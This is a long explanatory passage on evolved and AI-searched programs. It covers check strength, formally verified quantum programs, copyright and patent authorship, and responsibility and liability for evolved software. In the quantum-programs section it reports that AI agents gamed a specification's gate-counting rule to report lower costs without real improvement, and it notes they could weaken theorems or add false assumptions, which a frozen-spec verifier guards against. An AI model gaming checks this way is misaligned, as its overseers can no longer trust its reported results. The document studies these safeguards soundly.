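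An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Researchers who later analysed Thompson's circuit found that it reacted to the length of each pulse within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, although they detected no activity during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate components behaved the same way. The researchers suspected that electric charge was building up slowly, but they couldn't confirm it.

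Each new pulse returned the circuit's feedback loops to the same fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, so errors were very unlikely to build up over months of use. For an engineer who wants to know whether the circuit will drift, this may matter more than a full account of how it measures time.

Sometimes nobody needs to explain how a new design works, because it only has to do the same thing as an old one. AlphaEvolve simplified an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips by removing unnecessary bits. Google required the new circuit to pass verification that it still worked correctly, and the chip's designers confirmed the change. Other design software later found the same simplification independently, so the benefit was modest. In Google DeepMind's 2026 review, chief scientist Jeff Dean says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that it went into the next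 generation of chips. An engineer can accept a design like that without finding it intuitive, as long as a check covers everything the circuit has to do.

### How much each check can establish

Checks differ in how many inputs they cover, and this table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spot tests | The program works on the inputs that someone tried | Any other input |
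| Held-out tests | Failures are probably rare on similar inputs | Rare failures, and conditions that the tests never varied |
| A complete check of a finished object | The object has every property on the list | A missing or mistaken property |
| Proof against a formal specification | The program meets the specification for every input it covers | Anything that the specification leaves out or gets wrong |

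Testing every possible input can be as certain as a proof, but it is practical only when there are few enough inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can try them all. With two 32-bit numbers there are about 18 quintillion pairs, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. For larger circuits, engineers can prove mathematically that the old and new versions are equivalent. The old version then serves as the specification, so any mistakes in it carry over to the new one.

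Developers can use fast checks throughout the search and a stronger one at the end. For example, AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for attention, a central calculation in language models, making the main part of the code 32% faster. Google compared each candidate with the original on random inputs. Human experts then had to examine only the final version, which they confirmed was correct for all possible inputs.

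A complete check also makes it less important to understand the search program. AlphaEvolve's matrix program could be full of pointless code, but the 48-multiplication method it found would still be correct.

### Proving programs that nobody can run

A proof is the only strong check available for some programs, such as large quantum programs that ordinary computers can't simulate and today's quantum computers can't run. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that searches for such programs and proves them correct. Teams of AI agents choose their own methods and discuss ideas at scheduled conferences, so it isn't a standard evolutionary search. But new teams can start from the best verified program so far, and they get feedback on each attempt to improve it.

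Researchers first write a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The specification states what the program must do and how to count the computing resources it uses. Agents then fill the gaps left for the program, its resource count and the proofs.

The correctness statement is a Hoare triple, which consists of a condition on the input, a program, and a condition on the output. A simple example is

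{x > 4} x := x + 1 {x > 5}.

If x is greater than 4 at the start, it will be greater than 5 after the program adds 1. A proof works backwards from the output. For x + 1 to be greater than 5, x must have been greater than 4. In a quantum program, a condition can hold to a degree between 0 and 1. The triple (input condition, program, output condition) then requires the output to satisfy its condition at least as well, on average, as the input satisfied its own. The program must also finish, so it can't meet a requirement by running forever.

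The agents can edit files in their workspace, so they could cheat by weakening a theorem, changing a definition or adding a false assumption. A separate verifier therefore compares every submission with a frozen copy of the specification. People have to review the specification before a run, but they don't need to check each proof.

For all five problems that the researchers chose, the system found programs that use fewer resources. For four of the problems, they measured resource use as the number of qubits (quantum bits) multiplied by the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive operations on error-corrected quantum computers.

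| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the arcsine function | More than 108 million | 370,000 | More than 290 times |
| How hydrogen fuel slows particles in a fusion reaction | 5.42 quadrillion | 459 trillion | 11.8 times |
| A molecule's response to light | 4.98 quadrillion | 606 trillion | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 trillion | 437 billion | 2.5 times |

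The largest reduction, for arcsine, depended least on formal proof. The agents first considered only circuits that an ordinary computer can simulate, and could test each one in seconds. That search cut the cost by a factor of about 260, to about 415,000. Proof then let them use operations that are hard to test, which lowered the cost by another 11%. The fusion program uses 4,338 qubits, far too many to simulate, so tests could not have replaced proof there.

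These proofs guarantee only that a program meets its specification, and some early specifications were wrong. Agents exploited how one specification counted Toffoli gates, another quantum operation, and reported a lower count without improving the circuit. The proof was valid, but the counting rule didn't reflect what the researchers wanted. The separate verifier couldn't catch this because nobody had altered the specification. Shirobokov and colleagues say people and agents closed such loopholes by revising the specifications.

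A specification can also describe the real problem incompletely. The score, qubits multiplied by T gates, leaves out the physical layout of the qubits and the work of moving data between them. It also gives equal weight to a 10% saving in either number, although early quantum computers will probably be shorter of qubits than of T gates. The gate count leaves out measurements, and one of the main savings in the program for the light-sensitive molecule comes from clearing spare qubits by measurement. If measurement were slow on a particular machine, the proof would still hold, but the program would save less time than expected from the gate count.

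A specification can also be too strict. The one for the light-sensitive molecule requires the right answer even for states that can't occur in nature, which may rule out more efficient programs. A proof can cover just part of a result. In the work on quantum error-correcting codes, Lean checked the algebraic core of the theorem, and people revised and checked the rest.

### A checklist for accepting an evolved program

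1. **Save the exact program, along with its seed program, evaluator and history.** When researchers repeated a successful step ten times, they typically got no exact copy of the original.
2. **Try tuning a simpler, earlier version.** On the triangle problem, a tuned program from the middle of a run scored 0.886, against 0.521 for the final one.
3. **Compare the chosen program with its seed on tests that the search never used.** One of ShinkaEvolve's contest programs lost 1,610 rating points on private tests after its public score had improved.
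4. **List everything that stayed the same during the search, then vary it.** Thompson's circuit coped with new frequencies but not with a cool evening or another part of the chip.
5. **Look for inputs that the code can't handle.** Google's scheduling formula divides by zero if a job needs no memory.
6. **Remove parts and see what changes.** A wiring diagram would not have shown that one of Thompson's apparently disconnected cells was essential.
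7. **Limit what the program can affect, and keep the old version ready.** Google's rule only ranks machines that can already run the job. Without such limits, a hidden failure like OpenEvolve's loss of 1,995 points could do serious damage.
8. **Use the strongest check that the task allows.** GenProg's patches passed the tests its evaluator ran, but almost all of them were wrong.
9. **Before relying on a proof, read the specification and its rules for counting costs.** The quantum agents lowered a gate count without improving the circuit.

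## Establishing who counts as author, inventor and owner

A company that accepts an evolved program may want to stop rivals from copying it, patent the method inside it or publish the result. Copyright protects the way someone wrote a program, and it requires an author. A patent protects an invention, such as a new device or process, and it requires an inventor. Custom determines who gets scientific credit. The person who wrote the goal may have a good claim to one of these and almost none to another.

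### What people contribute

People can choose the problem, write the evaluator, supply a seed program and pick the ingredients or hints. They can also steer the search while it runs, choose the final program and edit it. Steering is the least familiar, because most evolutionary coding agents run without interruption.

In *EvoMaestro*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) describe an interface for steering the search. It displays the candidate programs as a branching tree and gives the user four controls. "Suggest" sends the language model advice about how to change a chosen program, "Merge" combines two programs, and "Ban" stops a program from becoming a parent. The fourth control pauses the search or advances it one candidate at a time.

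One of the researchers, a PhD student in theoretical computer science, used the interface for about 16 hours over seven days to work on routing traffic through a large cluster of AI computers joined by optical switches. The student had GPT-5 write the seed program. After 92 candidates, the student saw that the leading programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and told the model to keep searching until just before the time limit. The best score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Merging the earlier leader with a program that used a different method gave 45,000, and the best of more than 200 candidates reached 45,800.

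The student never wrote any code. Nobody ran the same search without steering, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. In a separate test, 12 people found EvoMaestro easier to follow than ShinkaEvolve's interface, but the test didn't measure whether steering produces better programs.

Liang and colleagues say the expert's role shifts from co-author to "curator and strategist". Under copyright law, that shift would weaken the expert's claim to authorship, because a curator who picks a painting for an exhibition doesn't become its author.

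### US copyright needs a human author

The leading US case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (Millett, 2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal.

The Copyright Act doesn't define "author", but the court found that many of its rules make sense only for people. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, for example, and some rights pass to a surviving spouse or children. Thaler pointed out that a company can count as the author of its employees' work. The court replied that an employer is only "considered" the author under the Act, taking over a status that first belonged to a human creator.

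On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. That ended the case. The Court can still take up the question later, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026).

The court didn't decide whether building and using the machine made Thaler the author, which is the question that matters most to a developer, because he raised that argument too late. He had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked autonomously. The court did say that a person who uses AI can be the author of the resulting work.

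The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) covers how much a person must do to hold copyright in work made with AI. The Office concluded that people keep the copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in AI output. Copyright can also protect their creative changes to the output or creative arrangement of it. Prompts alone aren't enough, because with current technology they give the user too little control over the details.

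The U.S. Copyright Office is now defending this position against Jason Allen, who entered at least 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make a picture. Its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and turns down several attempts. It also cites *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a software case in which a woman told a team of programmers what tasks the software should perform and how it should sort data. She wrote no code and didn't understand any computer language, and the court held that she wasn't an author.

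Her role was close to that of someone who writes a goal, although an evaluator sets much stricter requirements than a conversation with programmers. But an evaluator controls what a program does, while copyright protects how someone expressed it in code. A developer who adds more tests gains more control over the program's behaviour, but the search may still write almost every line. Pelleriti and colleagues found that repeating a step with the same prompt typically produces different code. The Office makes a similar point with a Midjourney prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher", which produced twelve quite different pictures.

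Another of the Office's arguments fits evolution less well. Allen could only accept or reject each picture, and the Office found no sign that the first 623 prompts had affected the last one. In an evolutionary run, later programs build on earlier ones, so a user's early suggestions can shape the final code. The 2025 report also left room for tools that let people control individual elements, as Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains. Allen's case was still pending in late November, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

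The table applies these principles to evolved code. The answers are predictions, because the recent disputes concern pictures.

| Contribution | Likely effect on US copyright in the evolved code |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | None, because a problem is an idea |
| Writing the evaluator | None, though the evaluator has its own copyright if a person wrote it |
| Writing the seed program | Covers the parts that remain recognisable |
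| Picking ingredients or giving hints | Usually none, unless the person's own code ends up in the result |
| Steering with suggestions, merges and bans | Probably none in the Office's view, but untested |
| Choosing the winner | None in the Office's view |
| Editing the winner | Covers the edits, if they are creative enough |

The claim to copyright is even weaker for programs produced by classical genetic programming. The Office's manual, which the Thaler court quoted, excludes anything made by a machine that "operates randomly or automatically without any creative input or intervention" from a person. That describes crossover fairly well. A developer who chose the functions and terminals could call this choice creative input, but it is very different from choosing the lines of the final program.

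A pending lawsuit may clarify how much a hand-written seed program counts toward authorship, because it also involves a person's own work that a machine then transformed. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset and had AI software redraw the picture in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Copyright Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May 2026, according to Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026).

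Most evolved code will be one function inside a larger program that people wrote. The Office can register such a program if the applicant briefly disclaims any AI-generated part that is more than trivial. Similarly, it registered the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its text and pictures, but not the Midjourney pictures. The program's owner could therefore sue someone who copied all of it, but might have no claim against someone who took only the evolved function. Copyright does not cover the underlying algorithm even when the code is written entirely by hand, so a rival can always write a new version of the algorithm.

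### The UK credits whoever made the arrangements

When a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as its author. The rule covers computer programs, which count as literary works. Copyright in a computer-generated work lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made.

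A developer who wrote the evaluator, supplied the seed program and started the run seems to fit that description. But the employer paid for the run and another company built the search system, so either could also claim to have made necessary arrangements. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court decided that the author of the images shown during a video game of pool was the person who had designed the game and written its software, not the player. A developer who writes an evaluator does far more than a player but hasn't written the search software, so the case could be used for or against the developer.

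UK copyright protects a literary work only if it is original, and courts usually look for an author's own creative choices. It is also unclear how a work with no human author could pass that test.

In a report of March 18, 2026, the UK government concluded that section 9(3) could be repealed, but proposed to keep monitoring its use for now. Newton (2026), in *UK Government Report On Copyright And AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*, calls even this conclusion "less than definite" and says that the consultation found the section uncertain and little used. The government set no timetable for changing copyright law, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consultation On Copyright And Artificial Intelligence*. A company that relies on section 9(3) should plan for the possibility that new works will lose this protection.

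### An inventor has to conceive the solution

Patents look more promising for someone who specified a function, because they can protect what a device or process does. But that person may not qualify as an inventor. In US law, an inventor is a person who conceives the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working solution. Courts have held that a general goal or a research plan isn't enough.

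Thaler also went to court over patents, after naming another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing emergency light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court that handles patents held that an inventor must be human. The US Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, as The Decoder notes in *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little*. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in 2023, but said the outcome might well have been different if he had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

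Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) discusses new guidance that the US patent office issued in November 2025. The guidance applies the ordinary test of conception to inventions made with AI and treats the AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment. It replaced guidance from 2024, which had said that someone who designs or trains an AI system to get a particular solution to a specific problem could sometimes be an inventor. Writing an evaluator resembles that work, so someone who writes one can no longer rely on the 2024 guidance to argue that they are an inventor. They can still be an inventor if they conceived the solution as well as the test.

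The search may find the solution before anyone has thought of it. In *Amgen v. Chugai* (1991), a dispute about a gene, the appeals court accepted that an inventor sometimes can't form a definite idea until an experiment succeeds. On that reasoning, a developer who studied the winning program and worked out its method could argue that they conceived the invention at that point. The argument would be much weaker for someone who only noticed a high score.

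People have received patents on evolved designs. In 2005, the US patent office granted Martin Keane, John Koza and Matthew Streeter a patent on an improved controller, a device that keeps a machine or process close to a target such as a set temperature. The three had presented a paper on an improved general-purpose controller in 2002, with "automatic synthesis using genetic programming" in its title. Langdon lists the paper in *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for John Koza*.

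The patent names people as inventors even though evolution was used, but this is weak evidence that they met the legal test, because the patent office normally accepts the names on an application unless there is a reason to doubt them. An evolved formula can also fail to qualify because a patent can't cover mathematics alone. That could be an obstacle to patenting a new way to multiply matrices, whoever conceived it.

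### Contracts and secrets

A contract between a customer and the provider of a search system can settle which of them owns any rights in the output, but it can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise. Beyer doesn't discuss ownership in the announcement of AlphaEvolve's general release, so customers have to check the service terms. They should also check whether the provider may reuse the seed program, the evaluator or the results, and whether another customer could receive the same code.

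If a contractor writes the evaluator, the contract should cover its ownership too. The evaluator may be worth more than the program it selected, because its owner can run the search again when conditions change.

Trade secret protection doesn't depend on authorship. It covers information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This suits an evolved scheduler that runs only in a company's own data centre. It suits code that customers can reverse-engineer less well, and protection ends when the owner publishes the code, as Google did with its scheduling formula.

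Secrecy also gives no protection against someone who finds the same thing independently. That is a real risk when a rival can write a similar evaluator and run a similar search. AlphaEvolve's simplified arithmetic circuit, for example, was also found independently.

### Credit in research papers

Research papers can describe each contribution separately, which copyright and patent law rarely do. The papers that introduced FunSearch and AlphaEvolve list 12 and 18 authors respectively, all of them people, and credit the systems in the text.

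People who help to state the goal aren't always named as authors. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems behind AlphaEvolve's first mathematical discoveries, but the paper reporting those discoveries doesn't list them among its 18 authors. They are authors on the larger study that followed. The student who steered the search in the EvoMaestro demonstration is an author on that paper. GPT-5, which wrote the seed program, appears only in the description of the method.

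Other people's related work can make credit harder to divide. A paper that credits the 48-multiplication result only to "AlphaEvolve" leaves out the people who wrote the evaluator, Igor Kaporin's earlier method, and the later version without complex numbers by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic. Readers would learn more from a short statement of who chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and seed program, gave hints and checked the result.

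### Should the person who wrote the goal get the credit?

Supporters of a broad view of authorship can point to photography. In 1884, the US Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting, even though a camera had made the image. A person who writes an evaluator also makes decisions that a machine carries out, and may revise the evaluator dozens of times. That person isn't taking credit from a human painter or programmer, as the collector or the woman in *S.O.S.* would have been.

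Selection could provide another argument for human authorship. Some respondents to the Copyright Office's 2023 call for comments favoured "authorship by adoption", which Schwabe describes as choosing the output that best reflects the creator's vision. Choosing among candidates is central to evolution, but the evaluator makes almost all the choices, and the person may see only the last few programs.

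The comparison with photography is imperfect because anyone can see the pose and lighting in the portrait, while a goal such as "minimise the distance walked" doesn't appear in any particular line of a route planner. A broad rule could also let one person claim thousands of programs after a search that cost $20. The Copyright Office heard concerns that large amounts of AI output would weaken people's incentive to create.

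The person who writes the evaluator has a weaker claim to copyright in the evolved program than to scientific credit for it. The evaluator describes behaviour, and copyright has never given the person who describes a program's behaviour control over the code that someone else writes to achieve it. Scientific credit shows readers who decided what would count as success, and it doesn't stop anyone from using the result.

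### One program under US and UK law

Suppose Dana works for a warehouse company and has written a 2,000-line planning program by hand. It includes a 30-line function that chooses routes. Dana writes an evaluator and gives the function to an evolutionary coding agent as the seed program. Partway through the run, she suggests treating each aisle as a single stop. Of the 60 lines in the winning function, 10 remain from the seed, the model wrote 45, and Dana rewrites the other five.

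| Part | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| The other 1,970 lines | The company owns the copyright, because Dana wrote them as part of her job | The same |
| Dana's 15 lines in the function | The company owns the copyright if they are creative enough | The same |
| The model's 45 lines | Probably no copyright | Possibly copyright for 50 years under section 9(3) |
| The idea of treating an aisle as one stop | No copyright, but Dana could be the inventor if it is new and part of a patentable method | Much the same |

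If a rival copies the whole program, the company has a strong case in either country. If the rival takes only the function, the US claim depends on Dana's 15 lines, which a court might find too short or too ordinary to protect. In the UK, the company could try to claim all 60 lines. The rival would reply that section 9(3) applies only when a work has no human author, and that Dana wrote a quarter of this one. The company might then argue that the model's 45 lines are a separate work, but a court might well disagree.

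The patent depends on where the aisle idea came from. If the search had found it without Dana's suggestion, neither country would accept the coding agent as the inventor, and Dana would have to show that she did more than approve the result. A dated record of her suggestion, with the programs from just before and after it, would be her best evidence that the idea was hers.

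## Assigning responsibility for behaviour nobody wrote

When hand-written software harms someone, an investigator can often trace the harm to a line of code and then to the person who wrote it. In an evolved program, that line may have no human writer. Some philosophers conclude that nobody may be to blame for the harm.

### Matthias's argument

The best-known version of this view is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument has five steps.

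1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that tells the operator what it will do, so the operator answers for using it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
3. The maker of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
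4. Often the operator can't either, because the machine works too fast or has information that the operator lacks.
5. For some harms, therefore, there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and they miss a business meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waits will improve in the long run, but couldn't have predicted this wait. Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines.

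Matthias thinks genetic programming involves an especially severe loss of control. The designer of a neural network still chooses its structure, and the user of a simpler genetic algorithm chooses the symbols that make up a solution. In genetic programming, according to Matthias, the programmer loses even this control and creates "a machine that programs itself".

This overstates the loss, because the developer still chooses the functions, the terminals and the evaluator, as Koza and Poli's five preparatory steps show. Evolved programs also fit the argument less well than the lift does, because the lift keeps learning after installation. Most evolved programs stop changing before release, so people can read, test and rerun the finished code.

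### Who still has control?

One reply is that step 3 is false. Although the developer doesn't choose the lines of the program, they do control the evaluator, and somebody decides whether to release the result. This reply is convincing for the cache policy that kept everything, because a one-line check in the evaluator would have prevented that behaviour.

Thompson's tone-detecting circuit is a harder case, because nobody could have predicted how it would work. But anyone selling it for outdoor use would have known that it evolved in a warm laboratory, and could have tested it in the cold. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, a paper on medical AI, states the usual knowledge condition as what a person knows or should reasonably be expected to know. By that standard, a seller who never tested the circuit in the cold has no excuse, even if nobody can explain the physics.

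Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as a different point. Responsibility for the decision to release is central when a program no longer changes, because release is the last chance to stop a defect before it reaches anyone.

### Do existing practices already assign blame?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, the philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that such a gap exists and presents moral responsibility as a flexible process that can cope with new technology. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the case as a dilemma in which neither option leaves a gap. If we can trace the harm to a person, we can hold that person responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, then it was a mistake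 to demand that someone take the blame.

*Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, asks how designers could be blamed in a way that tracks the harm a network caused when the network is so opaque. The same question applies to evolved programs and is easier to answer there. An investigator can rerun the program on the same inputs, search its history for the edit that introduced the behaviour, and check whether the evaluator could have detected that behaviour.

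In the other half of the dilemma, we can't trace the harm to anyone. Tigard and Matthias agree that nobody is then responsible, which is most of what Matthias's argument needs, but they disagree about whether anything is missing. A family that wants to know why a relative died would probably say that something is missing.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant challenge step 1. People routinely act without full knowledge or control, and we still hold them responsible. Drawing on other philosophers, Vallor and Vierkant argue that this is justified partly because being held to account teaches people to act more responsibly. Blaming a developer who didn't test for an obvious failure should make other developers more likely to test for it. This justification is weaker when no reasonable test would have found the problem, because developers then learn little from the blame.

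### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that such gaps exist but argue that they are several different problems and that learning machines are not the only cause. The table applies their four types to evolved software.

| Type of responsibility | What it requires | How evolution can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame for a wrong | Each person can say that they didn't foresee the behaviour |
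| Moral accountability | People can explain their actions to one another | A user can't explain why the program made a choice |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explain their decisions to citizens | A private developer's evaluator settles a question of public policy |
| Active responsibility | People know their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Everyone works on raising the score, and nobody looks for what it omits |

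Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Long before learning machines, large organisations had trouble assigning culpability when many people each contributed a little to a bad outcome. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who accept that nobody will be to blame for some accidents. A bridge can collapse even though its builders took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates this if they kept the risk as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still dispute the standard for AI.

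Even given these replies, Matthias's conclusion still holds for an evolved program when its makers and users took reasonable care and every sensible check missed a harmful behaviour. It would apply to many more cases if the program kept evolving while in use.

### A late ambulance

In this invented case, a software company sells a dispatch program to a city's ambulance service. A developer at the company wrote the evaluator and ran the search on a system rented from a tool supplier. The ambulance service operates the program, and its medical director approved it.

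The evaluator replays last year's 10,000 calls in a simulator and returns the citywide average response time, without measuring any district separately. The old program averaged 9 minutes in every district. The evolved program averages 8 minutes in every district except Harbour, where 500 of the calls came from and the average rose to 15 minutes. The citywide average falls to 8.35 minutes, so the evolved program scores better.

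The program does this by parking idle ambulances close to the busiest districts, and no line of its code mentions Harbour. Saving one minute on each of the other 9,500 calls outweighs up to 19 extra minutes on each Harbour call, so the new program would still have beaten the old one if the average wait in Harbour had been almost 28 minutes. Three weeks after the launch, a Harbour resident waits 17 minutes for an ambulance and dies of a heart attack.

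The developer couldn't have known which district would lose or how. But it is common knowledge that an average can hide poor results for a small group, and a few more lines of code would have reported the times by district. The developer therefore has a large share of the blame.

The tool supplier knew that searches exploit whatever a score leaves out, but had no reason to know about Harbour and may never have seen the evaluator. The supplier's main duty was to warn customers and offer them ways to check their results. It would deserve more blame if its own AI assistant had drafted the evaluator.

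The ambulance service might have known before the launch that Harbour was hard to reach, and it could have measured the delay soon afterwards. Harbour makes about ten calls a week. If response times there normally have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, the weekly average has a standard error of about 1.3 minutes, so a six-minute rise would have stood out in the first week. By the third week, the service had no good excuse for not knowing about the delay.

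The medical director saw a 7% improvement and couldn't be expected to read the code. But the director could have asked to see the longest waits and the results by district, or started with a trial in a few districts. If the developer had supplied a false breakdown, most of the director's blame would pass to the developer.

Nobody foresaw this behaviour, but three of the four could have foreseen this kind of harm and done something about it. Each of them assumed somebody else had checked. The residents also have a complaint about public accountability, because a private company decided how to share out a public service when it chose which average to use. Even if the city would have accepted longer waits in Harbour in return for faster help elsewhere, its elected representatives should have made that decision openly.

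Suppose the developer had measured every district, the trial had gone well and the service had watched the response times every day. If the program then failed because of a rare combination of events that no sensible test would have included, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, though the family might still have a right to compensation.

### Negligence

A claimant in negligence usually has to show that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable, but the exact way it happened need not have been. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an unexpected explosion burned him. Britain's highest court allowed the claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps there, even if the explosion wasn't. By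 the same reasoning, the developer need not have foreseen the parking rule if late ambulances were a foreseeable result of a carelessly designed evaluator.

In the English case *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack, and the service had no good explanation. The Court of Appeal held that the service owed her a duty of care once it had accepted the call, but indicated that a dispute over how a service allocates scarce resources might be different. The defendants in the Harbour case would probably rely on that remark, and the family could reply that nobody had chosen to allocate fewer ambulances to Harbour.

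Causation could be difficult to prove, because the family must show that the patient would probably have survived if help had come sooner. Part of this is easier with software, because an expert can run the old and new programs on that day's records and compare when each would have sent an ambulance. Doctors would then have to say whether the difference in timing affected the patient's survival.

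*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* describes four ways in which liability can fail to match responsibility: no one is liable, the wrong person is, several people are, or several sets of rules apply. The family could face the last two together. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to deal with gaps in the existing rules, but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that national law, including the laws that put EU directives into effect, still governs liability.

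### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

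The software company in the Harbour case would be the manufacturer. If the ambulance service had evolved the program itself, it could be the manufacturer instead, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The service could also be liable as a manufacturer if it bought the program and then evolved it further. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability.

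The tool supplier's liability is less certain. The maker of a defective component can be liable, but a component has to be integrated into the product or connected to it. The search system only helped create the dispatch program, so a court might not count it as a component.

The rules cover death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. They don't cover purely financial loss, so Matthias's executive couldn't use them to claim for the missed meeting.

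A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider how people could be expected to use the program and what its users need. The family could argue that people expect a dispatch program not to leave one district without timely help. Showing that the old program served Harbour better wouldn't be enough, because a product isn't defective just because a better one exists.

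The preamble also states that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for behaviour that causes harm. That sentence concerns products that learn after release. The ordinary test applies to a program that stopped evolving before release, regardless of whether a person wrote the faulty line.

Once the family has enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. The material could include the evaluator and the search history, and the court can also require the company to present it in an easily understood form. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the program was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

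A claimant who faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or its effect, for example because the technology is complex, only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company might argue that a short, readable program isn't complex enough for this rule. The family could answer that the program's text contains no information about Harbour.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. This defence would fail for the Harbour defect, which could be found by grouping response times by district and required no new science. It would probably fail for Thompson's circuit too, because an open window was enough to reveal the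 fault.

The company also couldn't reduce what it owed the family by pointing out that the ambulance service should have noticed the delay. If both are liable under the directive, the family can claim the full amount from either, and the two can then argue over how to divide it. A contract can't take away the family's rights under these rules.

### Which countries have passed the law

The directive covers products that first reach the EU market or go into use there after 9 December 2026. The old rules continue only for products from before that date, so the directive's articles don't clearly cover 9 December itself. Germany's new act covers products from 9 December onward.

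Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published on November 3, counted only Hungary and Croatia as having finished putting the directive into national law. Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. That count missed Germany, which had published its act on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The Irish government has said it will meet the deadline but had published no draft law by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, a person suing a private company there will generally have to rely on the existing national law until the new one is in place.

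National versions will also differ. German courts will be able to order third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, to disclose evidence. These could include the company behind the search tool. Third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and if they don't disclose evidence, the product isn't presumed defective as a result. Eversheds Sutherland report that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule about difficulties of proof, which helps claimants. Hungary has restricted the defence that a defect was undiscoverable in cases about medicines.

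The UK isn't bound by the directive, apart from special arrangements for Northern Ireland. On October 8, 2026, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products under the UK's own strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says the consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and a final report is expected late that year.

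### Tracing code to requirements

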